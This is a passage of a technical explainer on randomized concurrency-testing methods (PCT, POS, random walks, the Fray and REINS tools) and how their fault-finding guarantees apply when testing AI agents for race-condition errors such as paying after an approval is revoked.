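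In *Fray*, Li, Kang and colleagues (2025) compared such methods on 2,664 existing tests from the large Java projects Kafka, Lucene and Guava. These tests normally pass. Each method had ten minutes per test. One method, the selectively uniform random walk, favours threads with more events marked as interesting still to run.

| Method | Tests that failed | Failures not caused by timers | Distinct faults reported |
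|---|---|---|---|
| Random walk | 291 | 141 | 11 |
| PCT, depth 3 | 323 | 125 | 9 |
| POS | 363 | 159 | 17 |
| Selectively uniform random walk | 368 | 137 | 11 |

Together, the methods found 18 distinct faults. Only POS found a Kafka fault that was about four years old. In that fault, one thread checks that a data stream isn't closed, another closes it, and the first then acts on its outdated check, as in C-R-P. Many of the other failures depended on timers, because Fray lets a timed wait end at any moment. Some developers declined to fix such faults because the orders were improbable.

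Although its guarantee is weak, the random walk found more distinct faults than PCT. This can happen when the dangerous gap is wide. In the example with five calls between check and payment, the random walk triggers the fault 49% of the time, compared with 37.5% for PCT.

*Concurrency Testing in the Linux Kernel via eBPF* (Xu, Wolff and colleagues, 2025) applies this kind of testing, in which a tool controls the order in which threads run, to the Linux kernel.

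### Letting a language model propose the order

*REINS* uses a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, to choose which orders to try. The model looks at which threads used which variables in recorded runs and reads the relevant code. It then proposes a possible fault and writes a plan, which is a short sequence of events with conditions on variables. The scheduler holds back threads that would break the plan and runs the others at random. If the program doesn't fail, the model revises the plan or drops the proposed fault.

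One of the faults it found was in SpiderMonkey, the JavaScript engine of the Firefox browser. A flag records whether any compiled code exists, and the engine skips a memory check when the flag is false. One thread removes the last block of code and counts none left. Before it updates the flag, another thread adds a block and sets the flag to true. The first thread then uses its outdated count and sets the flag to false. The model's first plan required only this overwrite, and every run followed the plan without crashing. The fault was deeper than the model had first assumed, because the crash also required the other thread to be using memory before the overwrite and again after it. The second plan added those conditions, and the engine crashed.

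REINS triggered the faults in 48 of 52 mostly small programs, each time within about 100 scheduled runs. The random methods needed thousands of runs on the hard programs, but REINS was still 100 to 1,000 times slower because of the model's reasoning. REINS found 769 of the 1,500 faults planted in larger programs, with five hours per program. The selectively uniform random walk found 731, the plain random walk 439, and PCT 489 at depth 10 and 413 at depth 3. Each method ran once, so REINS's lead of 38 faults over the selectively uniform random walk could be partly due to chance. REINS also found six unknown faults in two Mozilla projects, and developers confirmed and fixed three of them.

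Needing fewer runs would matter more in agent testing, where each run takes minutes. However, REINS does not guarantee a minimum chance of finding a fault. If the model never includes the revocation, even many clean runs may not have tested it.

### Threads and steps in an agent run

To use PCT on an agent, the evaluator must decide what counts as a thread and as a step. Events in one thread have a fixed sequence, so the agent's loop is one thread, and each sub-agent and each outside person is its own thread. A step is an event that reads or changes shared data or adds to a prompt. The model's tokens aren't separate steps, because they affect nothing else until the harness acts on them.

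Parallel tool calls are harder to divide into threads. Suppose an agent makes 100 batches of three parallel calls, waiting for each batch to finish before continuing, and a colleague may revoke an approval at any time. If each call counts as a thread, there are 302 threads, including the agent's loop and the colleague, but at most four events are ever ready at once.

In *Randomized Testing of Distributed Systems with Probabilistic Guarantees*, Ozkan, Majumdar and colleagues solved this problem for programs that exchange messages. Their method sorts events into chains as they appear and assigns the priorities to the chains. Each event in a chain depends on the one before it. The minimum chance of finding a fault becomes 1/(w² · kᵈ⁻¹), where w is the largest number of events that can be ready at once. In the example, 1/w² is 1/16, compared with 1/302 for separate threads.

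For a few parallel reads, simple shuffling is better than PCT. With four reports, shuffling gives each order a probability of 1/24, while PCT guarantees a probability of only 1/64 for an order that needs three constraints.

The test bench also needs to control the events themselves. Li and colleagues' tool can't reorder tasks that take turns on a single thread, so a harness that runs its tool calls this way would need a wrapper around each call. Agents can also get stuck, as the threads in Barnes could. If an agent keeps checking whether a lower-priority job has finished, the bench never runs the job. Lowering the agent's priority solves this but weakens the guarantee.

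### When the model changes its plan

The definition of depth assumes that the constraints force the failure no matter how the other events are ordered. A language model can break this assumption by choosing a different action when unrelated results arrive in a different order.

Suppose the invoice agent receives four reports in the order the reads finish, before the check, and chooses the vendor that is about to lose its approval only if one particular report comes last. The fault then depends on a third ordering constraint. With a separate thread for each read, there are six threads and seven steps, so the guaranteed minimum chance of finding the fault in one run falls from 1/42 to 1/294. The number of runs needed for a 95% chance of finding it rises from 125 to 880. The extra constraint would not be visible in the harness's code. If a barrier presents the reports in a fixed order, the constraint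 disappears.

A changed plan can also make the run longer. If the evaluator sets k to 23 and an unexpected result leads the agent to take 40 steps, no change point can fall in the last 17, and the guarantee no longer holds. Burckhardt and colleagues' tool estimates k from the previous run and has the same weakness. A hard limit on steps in the harness is safer, but a high limit lowers the guaranteed chance of finding a fault. With two threads and a limit of 200 steps, the minimum chance of finding a depth-2 fault is 1/400.

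### When the model errs only sometimes

An agent can also meet the bad order and still behave safely, because the model samples its answers. As in exhaustive search, the evaluator can think of each run as using a fixed table of answers, one for each prompt. Let p be the share of tables with which the agent has a fault of depth d. If the bench draws the order independently of the model's answers, each run triggers a fault with probability at least

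p / (n · kᵈ⁻¹)

For example, suppose the agent normally pays through a service that rechecks the approval in the same step, but in 5% of runs it uses an older service that doesn't. With two threads and 23 steps, the minimum chance of finding the fault in a single run is 0.05/46 = 1/920. The evaluator now needs 2,755 runs, at a cost of about $276, for a 95% chance of finding the fault.

When a run fails, the evaluator can save its order of events and repeat it with new model answers to estimate the probability of failure in that order. PCT produces rare orders far more often than normal operation does, so the failure rate across PCT runs does not predict the failure rate in deployment.

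### What a clean result rules out

The table shows how many clean runs an evaluator needs to rule out a fault with 95% confidence, for two threads and 23 steps. The numbers are rounded up to two significant figures.

| Depth of the fault | Agent always errs in the bad order (p = 100%) | p = 5% | p = 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 120 | 600 |
| 2 | 140 | 2,800 | 14,000 |
| 3 | 3,200 | 64,000 | 320,000 |

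If the agent always errs in the bad order, 140 runs at d = 2 have at least a 95% chance of exposing a depth-2 fault. Even if all 140 are clean, a depth-3 fault could easily remain, as could a depth-2 fault that the agent commits 1% of the time. An evaluator who picks d at random for each run, as Burckhardt and colleagues' tool does, should count only the runs made at the depth in question.

The result also covers only the task and starting data in the test, and only faults that the grader can detect.

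A clean result therefore satisfies the every-order criterion only if the evaluator can also show that no deeper fault is possible and can accept the remaining chance of a miss. Deeper faults are easy to rule out when the only events are C, P and R, because no order needs more than two constraints, but the evaluator could then simply test all three orders. In longer runs, a lock or an indivisible payment step can rule out the forbidden payment at any depth.
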